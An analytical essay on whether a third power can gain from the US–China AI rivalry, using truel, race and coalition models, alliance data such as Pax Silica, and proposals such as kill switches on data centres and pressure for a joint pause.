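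The leading AI companies have the capability that every middle power lacks. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Stanford HAI counted 19 notable models from OpenAI in 2025, 12 from Google, 11 from Alibaba and seven from Anthropic. Schweller's threshold would make OpenAI, Google and Alibaba the three poles and exclude Anthropic, which is another sign that such counts are a poor measure of strength.

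Segal notes that these companies could set technical standards before governments do, or cut a weaker state off from models and compute during a dispute over tax or regulation. They are also more unified than the EU, where 27 governments may argue for years over a decision that a chief executive can make in a day.

The companies' weakness is that their offices, staff and largest data centres are within reach of a government. Anthropic withdrew its best models to comply with the June 2026 export-control order. It had also refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). Companies can resist Washington and influence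 its policy, but they cannot yet compete with it as equals. Segal sees little doubt that the Communist Party is in command in China.

### Parity, partial control or rules

Almost no one who writes about middle powers expects one of them to catch up in every area, but writers disagree about how much a middle power could achieve without doing so.

Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, argues that no country outside the United States and China can realistically control every layer of AI, from chips to applications, however much it spends. Späth sees two separate contests. The two leaders compete for the frontier, while everyone else can get AI that is good enough without building it and should concentrate on managing its dependence. This strategy works because open models have repeatedly caught up with the frontier within months. It would fail if the leading companies found a way to keep others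 from copying their models, or if China stopped releasing its own.

In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) similarly think that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. (Ball has since joined OpenAI, which benefits when governments buy frontier AI instead of building it.) A country that adopts AI well could become richer and stronger, but it would not become more independent if it used somebody else's models.

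The advice to focus on adoption also assumes that being a few months behind will remain good enough. Segal warns that the gap could become permanent if advanced models can speed up their own development. In that case, trying to catch up would be futile, but relying on the leaders would be dangerous.

Brookings accepts that parity is out of reach but thinks partial control is worth having, because a country with alternatives is harder to coerce. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists four ways to get more control: specialise in part of the supply chain, align with one of the leaders, share sovereignty with other countries, or use AI from several countries. A country that aligns with one leader may get the best technology, but it gives up much of the independence that a third player needs. South Korea's memory chips show that specialising can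 provide leverage even over the leaders.

Others think Europe is already a third pole, in rules rather than technology. *Triadic Contest* (Cai, 2026) describes a three-way struggle over AI governance in which the United States puts innovation first, China emphasises state guidance and sovereignty, and the EU emphasises rules and rights. Schwab and colleagues provide some support for this view. They studied 20 jurisdictions, not including the United States and China, and found that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

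European rules would affect the main contest only if they changed the models that American and Chinese developers build for all markets. European privacy law had a similar effect because companies rebuilt their data systems to meet its standards and had little reason to keep weaker systems elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues give arguments for and against AI law having the same effect. A developer can sell the same model everywhere and write extra documents for Europe, which costs little. But the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and making a separate version for each market would be expensive.

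The EU would also have difficulty enforcing its rules. In Leicht's view, which Schwab and colleagues also report, the EU has repeatedly delayed its AI Act and would find it politically hard to punish frontier developers. The EU could close its market to a model that broke the rules, but Europeans would then lose access to it, and Washington might retaliate. European regulators therefore have the most influence when a developer needs European customers more than Europe needs its model. This gives the EU another reason to want a good model of its own.

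## The AI contest treated as a three-person duel

The weakest player in a truel, or three-person duel, can benefit because the other two fire at each other. A third AI power could hope for the same protection only if its contest with the United States and China works like the game. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) is the closest published model, but it includes only the United States and China. In the model, their economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in a single encounter each does better by sabotaging the other. Adding sudden new weapons, repeated play or preemptive strikes increases the danger, while a build-up of shared risks can make cooperation worthwhile.

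That protection depends on the choice of target, which a two-player model leaves out. The mapping below, the four cases and their numbers are therefore original inferences from the rules of the truel.

### How well the rules fit

| Rule of the truel | The AI contest | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| A hit removes a player for good | No attack has yet removed a major AI power, though a decisive lead might | Unknown |
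| All three can shoot | The leaders can damage each other's AI; a third power may have only one weapon, such as control of a key component | Partly |
| Anyone may aim at anyone | An American ally can hardly attack the United States | Fails for most candidates |
| Players fire one at a time | Anyone can act at any moment, openly or in secret | Fails |
| Everyone knows everyone's accuracy | Public tests measure AI models, not the ability to disable a rival | Fails |
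| Shots are free | The shooter risks lost trade, retaliation or war | Fails |
| Nobody can enforce a pact | No authority could hold Washington and Beijing to a deal | Holds |
| Each would rather face a weaker opponent | The two leaders worry more about each other than about anyone else | Holds so far |
| Each wants to be the sole survivor | American leaders talk of winning; China's aims are less clear | Unknown |

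What each power wants is the hardest of these to judge. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" but think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. A third power might be content with security and reliable access to good AI. In that case only the United States would resemble a player in a truel.

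Even states that want only to survive might shoot, for the same reasons as in MAIM. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) think that states would prefer mutual restraint to a race, except when the rivals do not understand what is at stake, the project stays secret, or the rivals think they can still win.

The last exception changes who is likely to shoot. In a truel everyone shoots eventually, but in AI a power that still hopes to win would rather keep building, while one that is sure to lose has little reason to wait. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* likewise predicts that any first strike will come from a laggard that has realised waiting hurts its chances.

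### Four cases

Nobody has reliable figures for the chance that one AI power could disable another. Suppose that an American shot succeeds 50% of the time and a Chinese shot 40%, and that each shooter is chosen at random, as in Shubik's version of the game. The table shows each power's chance of being the last one left.

| Case | United States | China | Third power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third power close behind (30%), all fire at their strongest rival | 26.0% | 33.3% | 40.6% |
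| The same, but the third power holds its fire until one leader is out | 34.7% | 25.4% | 39.9% |
| Third power far behind (5%), all fire at their strongest rival | 47.8% | 42.1% | 10.0% |
| Third power close behind, both leaders fire at it first | 41.7% | 47.6% | 10.7% |

If the third power is close behind, the two leaders aim at each other and it has the best chance of the three. Joining in against the United States raises that chance by less than one percentage point. The third power should therefore do so in the pure game, but even a small risk of retaliation would make staying out the better policy. The decision matters much more to China, whose chance drops by about eight points if the third power stays out.

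No third power is that close today. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the next developer after China probably a couple of years behind. A lag in building models is only a rough guide to a country's ability to disable a rival. But if the third power hits just 5% of the time, it fares worst, because the winner of the leaders' fight usually beats it. To be the favourite, it would need an accuracy of about 24%, roughly half the American figure.

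If the United States and China tacitly agree to eliminate the third power before they turn on each other, its chance of winning drops from about 41% to 11%, even though its aim is no worse, and both leaders do better than before. The arrangement is fragile because either leader could gain by breaking it. China's chance of winning would rise from 48% to 52% if it fired at the United States while the Americans were still aiming at the third power.

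Scher and colleagues propose an open agreement that would have some of the same effect. The United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence, using sanctions where necessary and disrupting forbidden projects as a last resort. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold that Schwab and colleagues used to identify frontier developers. A third power could no longer catch up, but it would be safer from domination by either leader because they would have to stop as well. Its influence would depend on whether it had enough leverage over AI to earn a place on the executive council, which would start with only the two leaders.

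In the last case, all three can accept surviving together. Suppose any first shot would start the fight in the top row of the table. Each power's chance of being the sole survivor if it fired first would be 44% for the United States, 43% for China and 41% for the third power. Nobody has to shoot if each values lasting peace at more than 44% of the value of sole victory. A government would find peace easier to accept if it thought the winner might lose control of its AI.

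### A race instead of a duel

AI powers spend far more effort on building AI than on attacking each other's. In a race the players advance instead of shooting, and the contest ends when one of them gets a decisive lead. Suppose that in each period the United States has a 30% chance of getting one, China 20% and a third power 5%, and that at most one of them can succeed. In the other 45% of cases nobody does, and they try again. The third power then wins with probability

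0.05/(0.30 + 0.20 + 0.05) = 0.05/0.55, or about 9%.

| | United States | China | Third power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a decisive lead per period | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Chance of winning the race | 54.5% | 36.4% | 9.1% |
| Chance of winning a truel with these accuracies | 46.8% | 36.4% | 16.9% |

A third power close behind the other two would lose more if the contest were a race instead of a truel. If the three powers' chances of success per period were 25%, 20% and 15%, the third would win the race 25% of the time, the lowest share of the three. In a truel with accuracies in the same proportions, it would be the favourite, winning 41% of the time.

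The weakest player loses its advantage because runners do not choose targets. The odds are the same as in the random-target game that Toral and Amengual used for comparison.

A real contest could mix the two. The third power would then benefit from the leaders' fight only if it was racing too. If the leaders' attacks on each other halved each one's chance of winning in each period, the third power's overall chance would rise to 0.05/(0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05), or about 17%.

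### What race models predict about extra competitors

In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the first well-known model of an AI race, the danger comes from the winner's carelessness. Each of *n* teams has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first powerful AI, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity.

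If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), or 1 if that is smaller. Safety therefore tends to fall as the number of teams or their enmity rises. The next table applies the model's formulas to teams with an enmity of 0.5. By dropping all its precautions, a team can make up for the largest possible gap in skill when μ is 1, but only a third of that gap when μ is 3.

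| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, three teams | μ = 3, two teams | μ = 3, three teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 55.6% | 62.5% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| Everyone's skill | 41.7% | 53.1% | 15.7% | 22.3% |

A third team usually makes a disaster more likely, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill level. In that case only unskilled teams take risks, and an unskilled team is less likely to win when there are more teams. AI powers can see how well their rivals' released models perform, so the bottom row probably fits them best. In that row, a third competitor always increases the danger.

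Later models let the teams choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. In *To regulate or not* (2019), any number of teams share a fixed benefit in each round in proportion to their speed. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had language models play a similar game as rival companies. Unsafe development is faster, but the more of it the winner has done, the more likely the winner is to lose everything.

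In races with three to five companies, unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players, and the pattern differed between language models. This is weak evidence about governments, because some of the models could state the rules but lost track of the state of the game, and rewording the same game could change their choices.

### When self-interest favours a pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two countries would each choose to stop developing superintelligence. A country that races improves its odds of getting there first, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control, which is a disaster for both. *C* is the cost of that disaster compared with the benefit of a safe victory. If one country pauses, the other will also pause when

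*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − exp(−*B*)) × *q* − 1.

Here *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and *s* is the 85% chance that a racing winner keeps control. *B* is the boost from racing, equal to (1 − *s*) divided by the uncertainty about the technology. *q* is the rival's chance of winning if both pause.

In a winner-takes-all contest between two equal countries with little uncertainty (a winner's advantage *W* of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1), both race if *C* is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it trusts the other to do so, and above 8.9 each will pause whatever the other does. If *W* falls to 0.7, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9.

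The formula also implies that a weak country is harder to persuade. With only one chance in eleven against the leader, it would join a pause only if *C* was above 3.7. The leader would pause at any value above 0.8, even if its rival kept racing. Roussel and colleagues call the situation between these two values *subversion*, because the leader stops for fear of a disaster while the weak country sees a chance to overtake it.

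Their model has only two players, but they expect more players would make a pause harder to sustain. A simple extension to three equal countries supports this. Each country's rivals then have a combined two-thirds chance of winning, so *q* rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and the lower threshold rises from 1.6 to about 2.5. The upper threshold, above which a country would pause even if both others raced, rises from 8.9 to about 12.2. Both thresholds are still low for anyone who thinks uncontrolled superintelligence could cause human extinction. Roussel and colleagues point to expert warnings, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as signs that the perceived cost is rising.

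### What a third power gives up by standing aside

A truel player who fires into the air still has a loaded gun on the next turn. A third AI power loses little by holding its fire, as the first case showed, but it may be much worse off if it also stops building AI, because it gives up whatever chance it had of winning the race and has to rely on someone else's models.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) show why access to those models matters. In their two-country model, the first to develop human-level AI gets *A*, and the other gets a smaller payoff *B* from adopting it. A careful country beats a hasty one with probability *x*, which is less than one half. Mutual caution is stable only if the loss both countries suffer from haste is greater than (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, that loss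 must exceed 16. If the winner shares more of its AI and *B* rises to 60, the loss only has to exceed 8. A leader that restricts access therefore gives other countries more reason to race.

In June 2026, Washington restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, quotes the order as covering "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". Brookings explains that Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that some early testers, including Cisco, kept a preview version, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access. Washington has since lifted the order, but according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), the Commerce Department can withdraw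 access again.

AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* suggests when this is most likely to happen. A superpower preparing for a war fought with AI would guard its best systems closely, because other countries might leak them or pass on smuggled chips. As the two leaders focus more on each other, the third power becomes safer from attack, as in a truel, but it can rely less on either of them for AI.

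Anton Leicht's advice to middle powers seems to have shifted for similar reasons. In February 2026, Leicht and Ball recommended competing to adopt AI. By May, Leicht was arguing in *Cut Off* that economic and security constraints would soon limit access to the best models. In an interview with Reed, Leicht urges allied democracies to build their own, which would cost about $500 billion over four years. That is about $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what Brookings expects five American companies to invest in 2026.

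An essay from Forethought, a research organisation, argues that middle powers are unlikely to catch up and should keep their leverage instead. They could host American data centres, invest in the leading companies and be ready to withhold chips and chip-making equipment if the United States denied them frontier AI. The threat to withhold chips is like a shot held in reserve in a duel, except that using it would slow a leader's growth without disabling it.

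The third power's shot may weaken while it waits. If its accuracy in the first case falls from 30% to 15% and then to 7.5% while the leaders keep theirs, its chance of being the last one left falls from 41% to 25% and then to 14%. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* gives a reason to expect this decline, since AI that improves AI would keep widening the leader's advantage. Nuclear weapons and control of a rare component might hold their value longer than skill in cyberattacks, though the leaders can look for other suppliers of the component.

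Forethought's most drastic suggestion for stopping this decline is that middle powers demand kill switches on American data centres, so that they could destroy the centres if Washington withdrew their access after developing superintelligence. The United States would have to agree while it still needed its allies' chips, and trust several foreign governments not to use the switches for anything else.

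## Alliances and pivots among the United States, China and a third AI power

No middle power can remotely shut down an American data centre. For now, most countries with significant AI assets protect their access to the technology by staying close to the United States. Coalition theories do not obviously predict this alignment, because Caplow, Gamson and Schweller all describe cases in which the two weaker players combine against the strongest.

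### What coalition theory expects

The two weaker powers have a reason to ally only if together they can at least match the strongest. They cannot do so in compute, because the United States has about 72% of the world's total. Caplow expects no effective coalition in such a triad.

| Theory | Prediction | What states did in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Caplow, if the leader outweighs the other two | No coalition against the leader, and none that includes it | No major AI country joined China against the United States, but Washington recruited partners |
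| Caplow and Gamson, if the other two can outweigh the leader | China and the third power can combine, and in Gamson's theory they will | Japan, South Korea and the EU joined the American side |
| Schweller | The two weaker powers combine if both want to change the existing order | China and Russia are partners, but Russia adds little in AI |
| Wagner | A third power helps whichever side is in danger of defeat | No third power has come to China's aid |

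Caplow's theory explains why nobody formed a front against the leader. It does not explain why the leader went looking for allies.

One reason is that the powers' strengths in AI can't just be added together, because one power's strength may depend on another's. Suppose A, B and C have strengths of 60, 30 and 10, so A is stronger than the other two combined. If 25 of A's points depend on parts that only C makes, C can reduce A to 35 by withholding them. B and C together then have 40, so A needs C even though C looks negligible. The Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean firms that supply American chip designers are in a similar position to C. Another reason is that Washington can't be sure of winning, and people in coalition experiments tend to build the strongest coalition when victory is only probable.

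### Two clubs

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of semiconductors, critical minerals, energy and computing infrastructure. Brookings counted 24 signatories in September 2026, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. France at first opposed European participation, but in late June EU ambassadors authorised the EU to sign.

In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members. Yurieva, in *Who moves next in the global AI race?*, contrasts this organisation, which deals with governance, with the American group, which deals with the physical supply chain. García Herrero (2026), in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, writes that China's organisation focuses on open-source models and the Global South.

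Kazakhstan belongs to both, but Washington may not tolerate dual membership for long. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed a separate American statement on AI in June. Under the draft, a country could not belong to both Pax Silica and "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

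In November a smaller group signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. The EU is not on the list. The declaration sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

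### Why American allies side with the stronger power

The political scientist Stephen Walt argued in the 1980s that states ally against the most threatening power, which need not be the strongest. Japan and South Korea are close to China and North Korea, and an ocean away from the United States. For them, siding with the United States, the strongest AI power, is also a way of balancing against a dangerous neighbour.

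They also had American alliances long before AI mattered. A country that relies on American troops can't choose its AI partners independently of that alliance. Dependence on American chips, cloud services and models also limits its choice.

These motives are hard to tell apart when they all favour Washington, but events in June 2026 provided a rough test. EU ambassadors approved Pax Silica between 23 and 25 June, while Washington was still blocking access to Anthropic's two best models. If reliable access to models had been Europe's main reason for aligning with the United States, the block should have made approval less likely. However, the EU had been debating the question for months, so the timing may show only that large organisations are slow to change course.

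States may also choose allies for profit. Schweller thinks they often join the stronger side for a share of the gains, and Pax Silica offers members a place in a supply chain that Washington is paying to build. Allies who join for profit are less dependable than those who join out of fear, because they will leave if the rewards stop.

### Where the third power stands now

Dittmer's model classes relations between Washington and Beijing as either positive or negative, and events in one week of November support either label. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to tighten controls on AI chips. On 19 November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for their third summit of the year and spoke warmly of the relationship. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who call the détente fragile.

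In AI, the relationship between the United States and China is probably still better described by a minus, because each government wants to depend less on the other and Washington is deliberately slowing China down. An American ally with poor relations with China is then a partner in a stable marriage, and China is the outcast. The table shows how the ally's position would change with the signs, ranked from 1 (best) to 6.

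| US–China | Third–US | Third–China | Third power's position | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| − | + | − | Partner of the United States | 3 |
| − | + | + | Pivot | 1 |
| + | + | − | Suitor, with the United States as pivot | 4 |
| + | + | + | Member of a ménage à trois | 2 |
| + | − | − | Outcast | 6 |

If Washington and Beijing reconcile, the ally drops from third place to fourth without having done anything. It can protect itself by improving its own relations with China, which would also make it the pivot if the reconciliation failed.

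A pivot must have something both the United States and China need and be able to take it elsewhere, so good relations with both are not enough. Kazakhstan has signed up with both, but neither will change its AI policy to please Kazakhstan. The countries with the most important hardware, such as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, have the least freedom to move it. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, points to the non-alignment of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose members have more freedom but mostly control less of the technology.

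The EU is trying for something in between. Yurieva thinks it will most likely stay in Pax Silica while building its own technology and keeping its own rules, but does not know how long the other partners will accept this arrangement. The draft American letter suggests that some officials in Washington already reject it.

### Forethought's plan for middle powers

In an essay, Forethought proposes the most ambitious strategy for escaping this position. It predicts that American companies will probably develop superintelligence, after which the United States could account for almost all of the world's economic output. It argues that middle powers should exploit Washington's need for their help to stay ahead of China. By middle powers it means democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

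These countries would ask to buy frontier AI on the same terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces, in return for chips and diplomatic support. If Washington refused, they would be ready to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. Later they would demand kill switches on American data centres. Finally, they would ask the United States to design its superintelligence so that it refuses to help attack or dominate them.

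**Access for support.** American AI companies would welcome this deal because they want foreign customers. But they can't guarantee it, since their government can overrule them, as it did in June. Forethought hopes that access alone could keep middle powers prosperous indefinitely. Most factories, customers and skilled workers are outside the United States, and competition between AI companies might keep prices low. Access alone would not be enough if AI and robots made most of those workers and factories obsolete.

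**Withholding chips** is a real threat but, like any export control on chips, a slow one. If American compute stopped growing and China's doubled every year, China would still need almost three years to catch up. The threat would matter in a long race, but not if superintelligence were a year away. It would also weaken with use. Liu recalls that South Korea developed its own suppliers after Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to it in 2019.

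As in Simmel's bidding wars, an ally can demand major concessions from Washington only if it could really join China. An ally that would lose much of its security by switching sides can't demand much. Taiwan has the strongest leverage in the plan because it makes the most valuable chips, but it is also the least able to use that leverage, since it would have to threaten to arm the country that claims its territory.

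Turning to China is a more believable option for AI models than for alliances, because anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model without asking Beijing for protection. García Herrero reports that American models' share of use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, fell from around 70% to nearer 30% in a year. Having this alternative limits what Washington can demand in return for ordinary AI, but it would not help if China developed superintelligence and kept it at home.

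The credibility and danger of a threat to use kill switches depend on how many governments must agree to use them. Suppose five governments have switches. Each switch has a 1% chance a year of being triggered by mistake or by hackers, and each government has an 80% chance of being willing to use its switch if Washington breaks the deal. All these chances are independent.

| Governments needed for a shutdown | Chance of a wrongful shutdown in a year | Chance of a shutdown if Washington breaks the deal |
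|---|---|---|
| Any one | 4.9% | 99.97% |
| Any three | 0.001% | 94% |
| All five | Almost nil | 33% |

Requiring three of the five governments to agree looks like much the best rule. But a flaw in the switches could let one hacker trigger all of them, and American pressure could frighten all five governments at once. Under any voting rule, shutting down American data centres would also give the lead to China, which several of these countries fear more than they fear the United States.

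In several models of coalition, a weak partner can't trust a strong one after they win. A superintelligent AI that refused to be turned against allies would solve this problem. Forethought concedes that a binding version would require the United States to hand military and political power to AI permanently, which might seem insane to Americans. Outsiders would also find it almost impossible to verify. A more modest request by middle powers, to see the rules that govern the US government's most powerful AI, seems worth making now, while they still have something to trade.

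### Dividing the middle powers

The United States and China are better placed to divide and rule than the third power is, although Simmel described this as a strategy open to the third party. Five middle powers with a joint position on chips could hold out for better terms, but any of them negotiating alone has to worry that another will settle first.

The draft letter would help Washington prevent such a front. Its wording does not mention China and, as Brookings points out, is broad enough to cover a project among middle powers without China. The jealousy over rank that Simmel described could also help, because Washington now has an outer group, an inner group and a short list of countries that signed in San Francisco, and every government can see where it ranks.

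That may not be the purpose, since small groups are easier to run and an undated draft is weak evidence of a strategy. The effect could still be similar, because a country that hopes to move up a rank has a reason not to join anything Washington might dislike.

China has less need to discourage such projects, since a stronger and more independent Europe or Japan would weaken the American camp. China could still draw individual members away by offering cheap technology or access to its market.

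### Britain as mediator

Britain is trying a different role. In September 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, presented the country as an honest broker for a global AI agreement, according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants to use the year to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". The Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) says the government will seek this agreement before introducing an AI law at home.

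Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that he had just received a warning from the AI Security Institute (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The institute wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development.

Britain is not impartial in Simmel's sense, because it is an American ally and had signed the San Francisco Declaration two weeks earlier. Beijing therefore has little reason to believe its warnings. Kydd's model implies that Washington also has little reason to believe them if Britain seems to care only about preventing a disaster.

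The institute could avoid this problem by publishing tests that American and Chinese scientists can repeat, so neither country would have to trust it as a mediator. However, a test that reveals how to misuse a model would be hard to share.

The United States is a bigger obstacle to international AI rules than China. The News International's *US pushes ‘hands-off’ AI regulation at G20 amid China rivalry* (2026) reports that the United States has pressed the G20 for a "hands-off" approach to AI. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi did not ask Britain to help with that coordination.

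The most promising part of the Compact is the principle that people should stay in control, because both leaders have already endorsed some version of it. Britain might persuade them to let other countries sign up to what they have agreed. Independent checks on American and Chinese companies would be much harder to win.

### A deal over the third power's head

Washington and Beijing are already talking directly, so they don't need a go-between. During Xi's state visit in September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, insisted that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

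In November the US and Chinese leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that people should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he thought competition would continue regardless.

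A channel that stops the two strongest AI powers from misreading an accident makes every country safer, including those with no access to it. It resembles the "managed contest" that Cai proposes, in which rivals keep competing but agree on a few guardrails. García Herrero complains that nobody else had a say. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had backed a slower pace of AI development on 16 September, and eight EU members supported a call at the United Nations for control of frontier models. Neither had any visible effect on the summit.

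A middle power would have more to fear from a US-Chinese agreement that also controlled who else may have advanced AI. One precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which Washington and Moscow negotiated in the middle of the Cold War partly because neither wanted more nuclear powers. There could be good reasons for an AI version, such as keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, but it would also keep a middle power from turning to either country for advanced AI.

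Suppose there is a 30% chance that the United States cuts off a middle power from its AI in a given year and a 30% chance that China stops releasing its models. The middle power's chance of losing both sources is 9% if the two decisions are independent, but 30% if the United States and China decide together. In that case it would also lose its bargaining power, because neither country would have to outbid the other.

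There is little sign yet of a deal between the United States and China to police AI in the rest of the world. Washington tightened its chip controls in the week of the November summit, and Trump and Xi have not agreed to any limits on building or sharing AI. The two governments are unlikely to trust each other to police other countries when they can't settle a dispute about chips. But their rivalry doesn't rule out a deal, since Germany and the Soviet Union were also rivals before they secretly agreed to divide Poland in August 1939.

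### Pressing both leaders to slow down

Forethought claims the opposite, that strong middle powers could push the United States and China to pause or slow reckless development. A simple game shows when this could work. Suppose each country gets 6 if both pause and 4 if both race. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does.

Now suppose third powers can penalize any leader that races, for example by withholding components or closing their markets. If the penalty is more than 2, each leader does better by pausing, whatever the other does, so the third powers can bring about a joint pause that the leaders could not reach alone.

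The pressure must fall on both the United States and China, however. If it falls only on the United States, the Americans pause, China races, and China gets its best result. Pressing China is seriously difficult because middle powers have already used some of their best leverage against it. The Netherlands, for example, can't threaten to withhold its most advanced chipmaking machines from China, which has never been allowed to buy them. Middle powers still have some leverage. Liu says that Germany and South Korea purify about 69% of the silicon for China, and Chinese exporters need foreign customers.

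Europe's appeals in September failed, but they penalized no one, so pressure could still work. Their failure shows that the EU is far from applying any. Its members would have to agree to threaten the United States, their main protector, and China, one of their largest trading partners, at the same time.

### If the three were near equals

A third power strong enough to compel both leaders would bring the contest closer to true tripolarity, a condition about which Schweller and Wagner disagree. In Schweller's account, any two of the three could leave the other too far behind to catch up, so each would fear any agreement between the other two. Officials in Brussels or Tokyo would see a joint American and Chinese laboratory as a threat, whatever its purpose. The danger would be greatest if all three powers wanted to dominate.

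Wagner would expect the others to help whichever power was about to be overtaken. But an AI power may pull ahead by improving its own technology, without conquering anybody, and its rivals may not have long to respond. Suppose all three start with a strength of 100. If A doubles its strength every year while B and C each grow by 20% a year, A will be stronger than B and C together after about 16 months.

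B and C could gain time by sharing their research. If this raised their growth to 50% a year, A would need about 29 months to outweigh them. B can rescue C while giving up less than in Wagner's model, because B keeps the original when it gives C a copy of an AI model, but would lose a province or an army it gave away.

Copying also helps attackers. Wagner's two aggressors stop short of destroying their victim because each fears what the other will gain from the spoils, but two AI powers that pool their research to leave a third behind have no spoils to divide. The third power's best protection is that the other two would still have to worry about which of them would pull ahead next.
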